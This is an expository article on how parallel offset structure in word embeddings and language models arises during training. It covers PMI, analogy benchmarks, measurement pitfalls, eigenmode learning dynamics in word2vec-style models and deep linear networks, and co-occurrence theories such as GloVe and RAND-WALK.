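# How parallel concept structure emerges during the training of word embeddings and language models

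## What is parallel concept structure, and how is it measured?

Parallel concept structure is a regularity in the vectors that language models and similar systems assign to words. The step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" points in nearly the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen", and the step from "France" to "Paris" is roughly parallel to the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo". This regularity emerges during training, although the models are trained only to predict which words occur near each other or which word comes next. Much research on the inner workings of language models relies on it, because a concept that lies along one direction is easy to find and alter, as Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*.

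In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that people solve analogies such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by completing a parallelogram in a mental space of concepts. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. In 2013, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google, described the same operation on word vectors learned from text. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the closest word to the result is "queen".

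### Embeddings, activations and offsets

An embedding is the vector, usually a few hundred numbers long, that a model assigns to a word. Word2vec, a method from Google, gives a word the same embedding wherever it occurs. A large language model starts with an embedding for each token (a word or a piece of one) and passes it through layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The vectors these layers produce are called activations. "Bank" has one embedding, but its activations differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

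An offset is the difference between the vectors of two words that differ in one concept, such as woman − man. Some papers call it a task vector. Researchers usually compare two offsets by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of 0.3 is well above chance even though the offsets are more than 70 degrees apart.

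In a two-dimensional example of the parallelogram test, the horizontal axis represents royalty and the vertical axis represents gender. Man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), king at (5, 1) and queen at (5, 3). The offsets from man to woman and from king to queen are both (0, 2), so their cosine similarity is 1, and king − man + woman equals (5, 3), the position of queen.

If queen moves to (7, 2), the offset from king to queen becomes (2, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with (0, 2), an angle of about 63 degrees. The predicted point is still (5, 3), which is about 2.24 from queen but only 2 from king. A search for the nearest word therefore returns king, the word the calculation started from. Excluding man, woman and king as candidates makes the search return queen, even though the offsets are far from parallel.

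### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec learns from nothing but which words appear close together. Let P_i be the share of all words in the text that are word i, and let P_ij be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words fell at random, P_ij would equal P_i times P_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from that:

PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

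Suppose one word makes up 0.1% of a text and another 0.2%. By chance, the pair would have a probability of 2 in a million. If the actual probability is 16 in a million, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is about 2.1. A negative PMI means that the words occur together less often than they would by chance. The PMI is minus infinity if they never occur together.

A table of such values for every pair of words is a symmetric matrix, and the theory of later sections rests on its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that comes back unchanged except for its scale when one multiplies it by the table; the scale factor is its eigenvalue. Here is an invented table of associations between four words:

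| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| woman | 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| king | −2 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| queen | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying the table by the pattern (−1, −1, 1, 1), which separates royalty from commoners, gives the same pattern times 12. The pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1), which separates male from female, gives itself times 4, and any pattern at right angles to both gives zero. Two directions therefore account for all sixteen entries. The royalty direction is three times as strong as the gender direction, so it is the best choice if each word can keep only one number. A real vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000 eigenvectors, and ranking them by eigenvalue shows which patterns account for most of the table.

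Word2vec never writes this table down. In its usual form, skip-gram with negative sampling, it works through the text one word at a time, as Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) set out in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For each word i it takes a real neighbour j, and it also draws k random words from the vocabulary as decoys. Every word has two vectors, w for its role as the central word and c for its role as a neighbour. Training adjusts them to make the inner product w·c large for real pairs and small for decoys. The loss for one real pair is

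−log σ(w_i · c_j) − [sum over the k decoys n of log σ(−w_i · c_n)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns an inner product into the estimated probability that the pair is real. The group recommended 5 to 20 decoys for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew the decoys in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, and they randomly skipped very common words such as "the", whose company reveals little.

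What would a perfect solution look like? Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked it out for decoys drawn by plain word frequency. Suppose the vectors are long enough that every inner product x = w_i · c_j can take its best value independently of the others. Averaged over the corpus, the pair then contributes

P_ij log σ(x) + k P_i P_j log σ(−x)

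to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = P_ij / (k P_i P_j), so x = PMI(i, j) − log k. With one decoy per real pair, the unconstrained optimum is exactly the PMI matrix.

In practice the vectors are never that long. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) used 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, which is typical. Such a model can hold only a compressed version of the table, and Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine which compressed version that is.

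### The Google analogy set

Mikolov and colleagues introduced the standard test of parallel structure in word embeddings in 2013. They listed word pairs by hand and combined them into 19,544 questions of 14 types. Of these, 8,869 are semantic, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and 10,675 are syntactic, such as "great is to greater as tough is to what?" A list of 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions.

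Top-1 analogy accuracy is the share of analogy questions answered correctly. For a question a : a* :: b : ?, the scorer computes a* − a + b and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, excluding a, a* and b. The answer must match the expected word exactly, so a synonym counts as an error. Karkada and colleagues use this method. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, give a formula that uses straight-line distance and keeps every word in the vocabulary as a candidate, including a, a* and b, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

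The analogy test almost always fails unless the three query words are excluded as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, left them in and found that the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. He also tried excluding the query words but ignoring the offset, returning only the nearest neighbour of b. This got 70% of plurals right, because "bananas" is close to "banana" regardless of the other pair. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% right.

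Reversing the questions was perhaps more telling, because accuracy fell from 69% to 17% on American cities and from 90% to 53% on well-known capitals, even though the offsets are equally parallel in both directions. The offset from state to city is the offset from city to state with its sign flipped.

Overall accuracy during training largely reflects performance on geography questions. The "all capitals" category holds 4,524 questions, nearly a quarter of the total, while gender pairs, the textbook example, make up 506.

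### Checkpoints, and what each measure detects

For large language models, the question is when this structure emerges during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can run the same measurement on each one. Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints of OLMo, a family of models with public training data, taken after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. Researchers have measured quite different things at such checkpoints.

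| Measure | What it computes | What can raise it without parallel offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Offset cosine | Average cosine between the offsets of different word pairs for one concept | Two word classes that occupy separate regions |
| Top-1 analogy accuracy | Share of analogies whose nearest permitted word is the right one | Partners that are near neighbours anyway |
| Probe accuracy | Share of cases that a simple classifier sorts correctly from the model's activations | Any flat boundary between the classes |
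| LRE quality | How well one affine map (a matrix plus a shift) gets from a subject's vector to the model's answer | A map that rotates and stretches; a small set of possible answers |
| Steering effect | Change in the model's output after someone adds a concept direction to its activations | A common component in otherwise dissimilar offsets |

Offset cosine is the most direct of these measures, and its values are lower than the textbook picture suggests. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured it in word2vec vectors for forty relations of about fifty pairs each. The average was 0.295 for inflections such as plurals and 0.198 for encyclopedic relations such as capitals. Researchers sometimes report the cosine of each offset with the average direction instead, which gives a larger figure. By Fournier and colleagues' formula, an average cosine of 0.295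 between offsets corresponds to about 0.56 with the average direction, but fifty unrelated offsets would score 0.14 on that version.

A positive cosine also doesn't show that the pairs match up. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the partners within each relation. The average cosine dropped from 0.295 to 0.111 for inflections, but it dropped only from 0.198 to 0.170 for encyclopedic relations.

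They proposed a score for what remains, which measures how reliably the cosines between true offsets exceed the cosines between shuffled ones, with 0.5 being chance. Inflections scored 0.851 and encyclopedic relations 0.559. Capitals, an encyclopedic relation, are thus a weaker case of parallel structure than their analogy accuracy suggests. Karkada and colleagues point out that accuracy can also stay high while the geometry gets worse, because words spread out as a model uses more dimensions, leaving fewer competing words near the target.

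A probe detects something else again. It is a simple classifier, usually a flat boundary, fitted to activations that a researcher has labelled. Return to the plane and place six words in two rows:

- king (0, 1), man (4, 1), waiter (8, 1)
- waitress (0, 3), woman (4, 3), queen (8, 3)

A horizontal line at height 2 separates all six words by gender without error, but the offsets are far from parallel. They are (8, 2) from king to queen, (0, 2) from man to woman and (−8, 2) from waiter to waitress, and the cosine between the first and last is −0.88. The analogy test also fails, since king − man + woman gives (0, 3), which is the position of waitress, not queen.

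Offsets can also be parallel when no straight boundary separates the starting words from the end words. For example, three word pairs could lie in one column, with offsets running from height 1 to 2, from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 6. Starting words and end words then alternate up the column, so no single boundary can split them. This arrangement is natural for comparatives, where "bigger" is a step up from "big" but the words cover a wide range of sizes.

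The six words also show the limits of steering as evidence. Adding (0, 2) to king moves it to the female row, though not to queen's position. A model that read gender from the vertical axis would then start to write "she". A steering effect therefore shows that the model's later computation responds to a direction, but does not show whether individual word pairs are parallel. The size of the effect also depends on the size of the added vector and the layer where it is added.

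Linear relational embeddings (LREs) relate vectors by an affine map, which is more general than a constant shift. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) fitted one map for each of 47 relations, from the vector of a subject such as "Miles Davis" in a middle layer to the final-layer vector from which the model produces "trumpet". They scored the maps on faithfulness, which is how often the map gives the same answer as the full model, and causality, which is how often an edit computed from the map switches the model's answer to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar". For 48% of the relations, the maps recovered the answers for most subjects. A constant shift, as in king − man + woman, did clearly worse. This is decent evidence that a relation can be linear without a shared offset, though the shift in this test had to bridge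 two different layers, which word2vec offsets don't have to do.

Researchers are still discussing what a good LRE score reflects. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a faithfulness of 87.5% for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for the fathers of famous people in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They could predict much of this spread without using the relation, from how prominently the answer figured in the model's predictions after the neutral prompt "… is known for" (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations). On this reading, the score tracks how much information about the answer the subject's vector already carries. The score also rises when there are few answers to choose from, as with universities attended, where the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

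These limitations affect any claim about when parallel structure emerges. A probe may reach its maximum accuracy at a checkpoint where offsets are not yet parallel, and analogy accuracy may rise only because paired words have moved closer together. Some measures are especially unreliable early in training. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality to faithfulness because a model at that stage tends to predict the same token for every subject, so a map that always returns that token gets an almost perfect faithfulness score.

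## In what order does a word2vec-style model learn its directions?

A word2vec-style model learns the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table one after another, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues derived this order for a slightly simplified version of word2vec. Their solution gives the time at which each direction appears and, apart from an arbitrary rotation, the final vectors, using word counts and training settings alone. For this model, it answers the question Levy and Goldberg left open of which compressed version of the table the model learns. An earlier version of the paper, *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025), already contained much of the derivation.

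### From the word2vec loss to a factorisation problem

The simplified model gives each word i a single vector w_i, whereas word2vec has one vector for the central word and another for the neighbour. Let x_ij be the inner product w_i · w_j. Averaged over the whole text, with one decoy per real pair, the loss is

sum over all i, j of [ −Ψ⁺_ij P_ij log σ(x_ij) − Ψ⁻_ij P_i P_j log σ(−x_ij) ]

The factors Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ set the weight of each real pair and each decoy pair, respectively. They account for practical word2vec techniques, such as skipping common words or adjusting how often each word serves as a decoy.

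Training starts from small random weights, so all the inner products are close to zero at first. Near zero,

−log σ(x) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

At x = 1 the exact value is 0.313 and the approximation gives 0.318. At x = 4 the approximation is useless (0.018 against 0.693). Each inner product multiplies weights in pairs, so x² is of fourth order in the weights, and Karkada and colleagues call this the quartic approximation. If one drops the constant and doubles the rest, each pair of words contributes

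Ψ⁺_ij P_ij (x²/4 − x) + Ψ⁻_ij P_i P_j (x²/4 + x)

The next step is to complete the square. Let G_ij = Ψ⁺_ij P_ij + Ψ⁻_ij P_i P_j, the total weight on the pair. The contribution then equals

(G_ij / 4) (x_ij − M*_ij)² + a constant

where

M*_ij = (Ψ⁺_ij P_ij − Ψ⁻_ij P_i P_j) / [ ½ (Ψ⁺_ij P_ij + Ψ⁻_ij P_i P_j) ]

Minimising the loss therefore brings the inner product of every two word vectors as close as possible to the corresponding entry of the target matrix M*. The training program only processes sampled pairs of words and never computes M*, which is implicit in how often each pair appears.

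The factor G_ij still stands in the way of a solution. In raw text it varies enormously, because an error on a common pair counts far more than an error on a rare one. Finding the best low-dimensional approximation under arbitrary weights is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Karkada and colleagues therefore set both Ψ⁺_ij and Ψ⁻_ij to 1/(P_ij + P_i P_j), which makes G_ij equal to 1 for every pair. The loss becomes

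¼ ‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + a constant

where W has one row per word and the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. A classical theorem gives the best solution in d dimensions: keep the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues and discard the rest.

Constant weights also make it possible to solve for the course of training, because each eigenvector of M* then develops independently. Uneven weights multiply different errors by different numbers, which mixes the eigenvectors. In an intermediate case, where the weight G_ij is the product of one number for word i and one for word j, Karkada and colleagues could still solve for the final vectors, but they had a closed formula for the path to them only when the weights were constant.

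The reweighting resembles standard practice in that word2vec's own tricks also reduce the dominance of common words. Karkada and colleagues speculate that these tricks do for text what whitening does for images, which is to make the inputs uncorrelated and give them equal variance.

### How M* relates to PMI

When Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ are equal, they cancel out, and M* depends only on r = P_ij / (P_i P_j), the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI. In this case, M* = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) = 2 tanh(PMI/2), which follows PMI closely near zero and levels off at 2 and −2.

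| Frequency of the pair relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as often | 6.91 | 1.996 |
| 8 times | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Same as chance | 0 | 0 |
| One eighth | −2.08 | −1.56 |
| Never | −∞ | −2 |

The limits at 2 and −2 come from the quartic approximation. For a pair that occurs only as a real pair, the exact loss keeps falling as the inner product grows, but x²/4 − x has its minimum at x = 2. Levy and Goldberg showed that, for each pair taken separately, the optimum of word2vec with one decoy is the PMI. The simplified model's optimum is the PMI compressed into the range from −2 to 2.

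### Strong modes first

An eigenvector of M*, together with its eigenvalue λ_k, is a mode. To follow the modes through training, Karkada and colleagues use gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With a convenient unit of time, the weights change according to

dW/dt = ½ (M* − WWᵀ) W

Suppose that the starting weights already line up with the modes. Let s_k² be the variance of the embeddings along mode k, meaning the sum of the squared coordinates of all words in that direction. The matrix equation then splits into a separate equation for each mode:

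d(s_k²)/dt = s_k² (λ_k − s_k²)

While s_k² is small, it grows exponentially at the rate λ_k. As it approaches λ_k the growth stops. The solution is an S-curve,

s_k²(t) = s_k²(0) λ_k e^(λ_k t) / [ λ_k + s_k²(0) (e^(λ_k t) − 1) ]

and the mode reaches half its final size at about

τ_k = (1/λ_k) ln( λ_k / s_k²(0) )

A small example uses four words again, with invented entries that lie between −2 and 2:

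| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| woman | 0.25 | 1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| king | −0.75 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| queen | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

This matrix has three modes. Royalty, the pattern (−1, −1, 1, 1), has eigenvalue 4, and gender, the pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1), has eigenvalue 2. The third pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1), has eigenvalue 1 and groups man with queen and woman with king. It is an interaction between the other two because it measures how the effect of gender differs between royals and commoners. If every mode starts with a variance of 0.0001, the learning times are ln(40,000)/4 ≈ 2.65, ln(20,000)/2 ≈ 4.95 and ln(10,000)/1 ≈ 9.21.

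| Time | Royalty (λ = 4) | Gender (λ = 2) | Interaction (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2.65 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 4.95 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 9.21 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| End | 4 | 2 | 1 |

At time 2.65, the vectors for man and king are 1.4 apart, while those for man and woman are only about 0.15 apart. The model already separates kings from men but barely separates men from women. Once training ends, a word's coordinate along mode k is its entry in that mode's unit-length eigenvector times the square root of λ_k. Man ends up at (−1, −0.71, 0.5) and queen at (1, 0.71, 0.5).

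The learning steps separate more cleanly when the starting variance is smaller, and with a small enough variance they are visible in the loss. A mode with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about 4.4/λ to grow from 10% to 90% of its final size, however small it was at the start, but the delay before this growth gets longer as the starting variance shrinks. Lowering the variance from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 moves the first two learning times from 2.65 and 4.95 to 4.95 and 9.56, which doubles the gap between them.

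Because the modes arrive in order of strength, a large model stopped early has roughly the same vectors as a smaller model trained to the end. For example, stopping the four-word model at time 6 gives nearly the same result as limiting it to two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they use fully trained models of different sizes to show how learning proceeds over time. The equivalence is exact only in the limit of very small starting weights.

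### The same curve in deep linear networks

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had derived this S-curve for deep linear networks, which are neural networks without the nonlinear function that normally follows each layer. A two-layer one computes y = W₂W₁x. It can only represent functions that a single layer can, but it learns differently because the loss depends on the product of the two weight matrices.

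They assumed whitened inputs, which leaves one matrix to hold everything the network can learn: the correlations between inputs and outputs. This matrix need not be symmetric, so singular vectors take the place of eigenvectors, and each mode links a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output with a strength s. If a is the strength of the mode in the first layer and b its strength in the second, training follows

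τ da/dt = b (s − ab),  τ db/dt = a (s − ab)

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate. When a and b are both tiny, each makes the other grow very slowly, and the loss stays on a plateau. As they get larger, they speed up each other's growth until ab reaches s. For a = b, the product u = ab obeys τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), the same equation as for s_k² in different units, and the time to learn a mode is about τ/s times a logarithm. Saxe and colleagues also explain why a network with too few hidden units ends up with the strongest modes. Training can stall at other selections of modes, but these points are all unstable, so a small disturbance moves the network away from them.

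To test the formula, they trained networks on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The S-curves matched reasonably well for both a linear network that started from small random weights and a nonlinear one, though they warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. Psychologists had long used neural networks to model how infants learn concepts. As the review *Neural networks* (2023) recounts, Saxe and others showed in 2019 that linear networks reproduce much of this development, including how broad categories split into finer ones.

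Word2vec fits this pattern because it is also a linear network with two layers of weights, which map a word to its neighbours. Its inputs are uncorrelated in one sense, since each word has its own input unit, but some words are much more frequent than others. This is why the reweighting matters so much for the solution. Karkada and colleagues extend the theory to the case where there are no labels and the target exists only as a pattern in the sampled pairs.

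### How random weights line up with the modes

The S-curves assume that the weights line up with the modes from the start. A real model starts with random weights, but they align with the modes on their own early in training. While the weights are tiny, the term WWᵀ in the flow equation is negligible, which leaves dW/dt ≈ ½ M* W. The component of the weights along each mode k then grows by a factor of e^(λ_k t/2), so the strongest mode soon dominates any random mixture.

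Suppose one coordinate of the embeddings, listed across all the words, starts with 0.01 of each of the three modes in the four-word example. Its cosine with the royalty mode is initially 0.58. By time 1.5, the royalty part has grown to about 0.20 and the other two to about 0.045 and 0.021, so the cosine is 0.97. The variance along the royalty mode is still 1% of its final value, so the loss has hardly changed.

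Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this effect silent alignment. They observed it in networks with small starting weights and whitened data, and analyzed fully connected linear networks mathematically. They found that the effect weakens when the data are not whitened, which is another reason to expect word2vec to learn less tidily without the reweighting.

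For the word model, Karkada and colleagues proved the S-curves for aligned starting weights but derived them without a full proof for random ones. They rewrite the weights as a triangular matrix, with the strengths of the modes on the diagonal and the remaining misalignment off it. The misalignment between modes i and j, with λ_i the larger eigenvalue, first grows and then decays. Its squared peak scales roughly as (σ²)^((λ_i − λ_j)/λ_i), where σ² is the starting variance, so it vanishes as σ² goes to zero. The derivation drops terms that they expect to be small and assumes that alignment comes first. The argument is convincing for well-separated modes but less so for close ones. With σ² = 0.0001, the factor is 0.01 for eigenvalues of 4 and 2, but 0.63 for 4 and 3.8.

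Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, proved a related result for the same equation with general small starting weights. If the nonzero eigenvalues are all different and the starting scale is small enough, then for every k there is a period during which the model is within a chosen tolerance of the best approximation with k modes. Their proof applies only when there are at least as many dimensions as words, so it doesn't cover word2vec, which uses far fewer. They expect similar results with fewer dimensions but leave the analysis to future work.

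Their condition also shows how small the starting variance must be for the model to learn modes one at a time. Suppose the weights are aligned, every mode has the same starting variance, the largest eigenvalue is 4 and the tolerance is 0.1. If every eigenvalue is at most half the one before it, the starting variance must be below about 0.00006. If two neighbouring eigenvalues are 4 and 3.8, it must be below about 10⁻⁶². No practical training run starts with a variance that small, so modes of similar strength will grow together, and the order is only informative for modes whose eigenvalues differ substantially.

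### What the model learns from Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and the simplified model on a November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They dropped articles of fewer than 500 words, which left 1.58 million articles and 2 billion words, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words as the vocabulary. Each word's embedding had 200 dimensions.

One way to interpret a learned direction is to list the words closest to it. For the first direction in both models, these are names such as "jones", "david", "frank" and "michael", which are typical of biographies. The second direction's list includes "government", "council" and "established", and the third's includes "adjacent", "located" and "bay". Military vocabulary appears at the eleventh direction in word2vec and the tenth in the simplified model. By the hundredth direction, the lists make no sense to a human reader. One model's list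 includes "doctor", "bar", "lives", "disc" and "oregon", and the other's includes "il", "northern", "di" and "worker".

The leading modes of real text thus correspond to topics of Wikipedia articles. None of them corresponds to gender, tense or another concept of the kind that analogies test. The offsets for such concepts combine several modes.

The group also built M* directly from the word counts and factorised it without any training. They did the same with PMI and with positive PMI, which sets every negative entry to zero. The scores below include two similarity tests, MEN and WordSim353, which measure how well a model's ranking of word pairs agrees with a human ranking (1 would be perfect agreement).

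| Method | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Direct factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The analogy scores cover only about half of the Google set because the remaining questions contain words outside the vocabulary, but the comparison between methods is still fair. M* alone comes within two points of word2vec, using only a table of counts and one standard matrix operation, which took about ten minutes on a home computer. The simplified model's directions also match word2vec's closely, much more closely than positive PMI's do.

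PMI does so badly because it is word2vec's exact optimum only when the vectors are long enough to fit every entry. With 200 dimensions some error is unavoidable, so it matters how the method weights errors. Most pairs of words in a large vocabulary rarely or never occur together, so their PMI is very negative or minus infinity, and the infinities must be replaced with a finite number before factorising. These entries then dominate the squared error. A pair that occurs a thousandth as often as chance has a PMI of −6.9, and missing it entirely adds 290 times as much squared error as missing a pair that occurs 1.5 times as often as chance. In M* the ratio is 25. Word2vec's own loss also penalises these errors only lightly, because once an inner product is well below zero, lowering it further barely reduces the loss.

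Positive PMI avoids the problem by deleting the negative entries, which also removes information about which words occur together less often than chance predicts. This barely lowers scores on the similarity tests, but on analogies positive PMI scores 17 points below word2vec. Identifying similar words apparently takes less information than placing words so that their offsets are parallel.

The simplified model differs from word2vec in both its quartic loss and its reweighting. The quartic loss alone doesn't guarantee cleanly separated steps, because uneven weights still mix the modes, so the closed formula for the path also requires constant weights. Ordinary word2vec should therefore learn similar directions, but in steps that overlap more.

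The theory has some other limits. It requires a word to have the same vector in both of its roles, and WWᵀ can't reproduce modes with negative eigenvalues. This isn't a problem at 200 dimensions, since 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M* on Wikipedia are zero or positive, but it would be for a model with thousands of dimensions. The theory also requires small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights can fit their data while their internal features barely change, in which case there is no sequence of modes to observe. The experiments are also small by current standards, and M* describes only pairs of words, whereas a language model predicts the next token from a long context. Karkada and colleagues only conjecture about how the theory might extend to that case.

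### From the order of modes to parallel offsets

An order of modes is not yet a statement about offsets. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect the two in the deep-linear-network tradition. They study a network that learns about objects with two binary properties, shape and colour, and follow the cosine between two offsets during training: from circle to square among red objects, and from circle to square among blue ones. Two modes determine this cosine. One is shape itself, with strength λ_S in the network's internal vectors, and the other is the interaction of shape and colour, with strength λ_SC:

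cosine = (λ_S − λ_SC) / (λ_S + λ_SC)

The formula applies to the four-word example, with gender in place of shape and royalty in place of colour. At the start, gender and the interaction are equally weak, and the cosine between man → woman and king → queen is 0. It rises to 0.87 at time 2.65 and 0.97 at time 4.95, when the model has half learned gender and has hardly begun to learn the interaction. As the model learns the interaction, the cosine falls to 0.60 at time 9.21 and ends at 0.33. In this example, the offsets are most nearly parallel in the middle of training because gender is the stronger mode, and the model learns it faster than the interaction that makes the offsets less parallel.

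A smaller start gives gender more of a lead. With a starting variance of 0.00000001, the cosine peaks above 0.999 before it falls to the same final value. Yang and colleagues likewise prove for their network that the starting scale controls the maximum. The final value doesn't depend on it. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape, measured once in the inputs (ν_x) and once in the targets (ν_y), the cosine ends at

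(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

The offsets therefore become exactly parallel if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. This condition holds when a network has to name shape and colour separately, which explains why some earlier theories predicted exactly parallel offsets at the end of training.

To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues assume that the last layer is always at its optimum for the current internal vectors, and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each property. Real networks satisfy neither assumption exactly, but a deep convolutional network they trained on images of 3D shapes behaved similarly. Its cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. For word embeddings, the corresponding ratio depends on how consistently the words that appear near "woman" in the text differ from those near "man", compared with how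 the words near "queen" differ from those near "king".

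## Why do co-occurrence statistics produce parallel offsets?

Offsets are parallel when a concept changes a word's neighbours in the same way whichever word it applies to. Suppose "she" and "her" are more common near "queen" than near "king", and "he" and "his" less common, by the same factors that separate "woman" from "man". Vectors that encode those neighbours will then differ in the same way for both pairs. This idea, which dates from 2014, does not explain why text is so regular, or why the regularity survives when a model compresses a 10,000-by-10,000 co-occurrence table into a few hundred dimensions.

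### Equal ratios of probabilities

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, argued that ratios of probabilities carry meaning better than the probabilities themselves. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam". The ratios for "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, were close to 1. Applied to an analogy, the idea becomes the condition that

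p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) = p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

for every word χ, where p(χ | king) is the probability that a word near "king" is χ. Taking logarithms gives

PMI(χ, king) − PMI(χ, queen) = PMI(χ, man) − PMI(χ, woman)

so the rows of the PMI table for the four words form a parallelogram.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* that word2vec vectors that exactly reproduce the PMI table form a parallelogram if and only if this condition holds. Their proof uses the fact that, in an exact fit, every PMI value is the inner product of a word's vector with a neighbour vector, up to a constant. The condition then means that the difference between the two offsets has an inner product of zero with every neighbour vector. Since the neighbour vectors span the whole space, the difference must be zero.

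To derive their embedding method, GloVe, Pennington and colleagues required the ratio of two words' co-occurrence probabilities to depend only on the difference between the words' vectors, reasoning that vector spaces are linear. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, objected that this requirement assumes the linearity it should explain.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that is easier to test. Under further assumptions, chiefly that word vectors and neighbour vectors have the same geometry, the distance between two words depends only on PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). This sum must then be the same for all pairs in a perfect analogy. Across the 14 categories of the Google set, accuracy was indeed lower where the sum varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. But accuracy also tended to be higher where the pairs occur together more often. It was 95.4% for the capitals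 of well-known countries, whose median pair occurs 3,436 times in Wikipedia, and 9.2% for currencies, whose median pair occurs 19 times.

### A space without preferred directions

Word vectors with the usual number of dimensions cannot fit PMI exactly. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to PMI, the average error per entry was 17%. An analogy combines six inner products, and the gap between the best answer and the runner-up is typically smaller than this error, so in theory the method should fail.

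To explain why it doesn't, they modelled text as the product of a random walk. A vector c, which represents the current topic, drifts slowly over a sphere, and at each step the probability of word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w). Their main assumption is isotropy, which means that the word vectors v_w spread evenly over all directions. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is then nearly the same for every topic, and averaging over topics gives

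PMI(w, w′) ≈ (v_w · v_w′) / d

where d is the number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg had derived such a relation only for very long vectors.

Isotropy also reduces noise. The inner product of the offset between two words with each word vector should match the logarithm of a probability ratio, which gives one equation for every word in the vocabulary. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the offset has 200 unknowns and 10,000 noisy equations, so most of the noise cancels, as it does when one fits a line to many scattered points. Arora and colleagues proved that the relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words, which makes it about seven times smaller in this example.

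Korchinski and colleagues object that perfect isotropy would give the PMI table d equal eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues measured on real text vary widely. Equal eigenvalues would also mean that a word2vec-style model learns all its directions at once, so there would be no learning order to explain.

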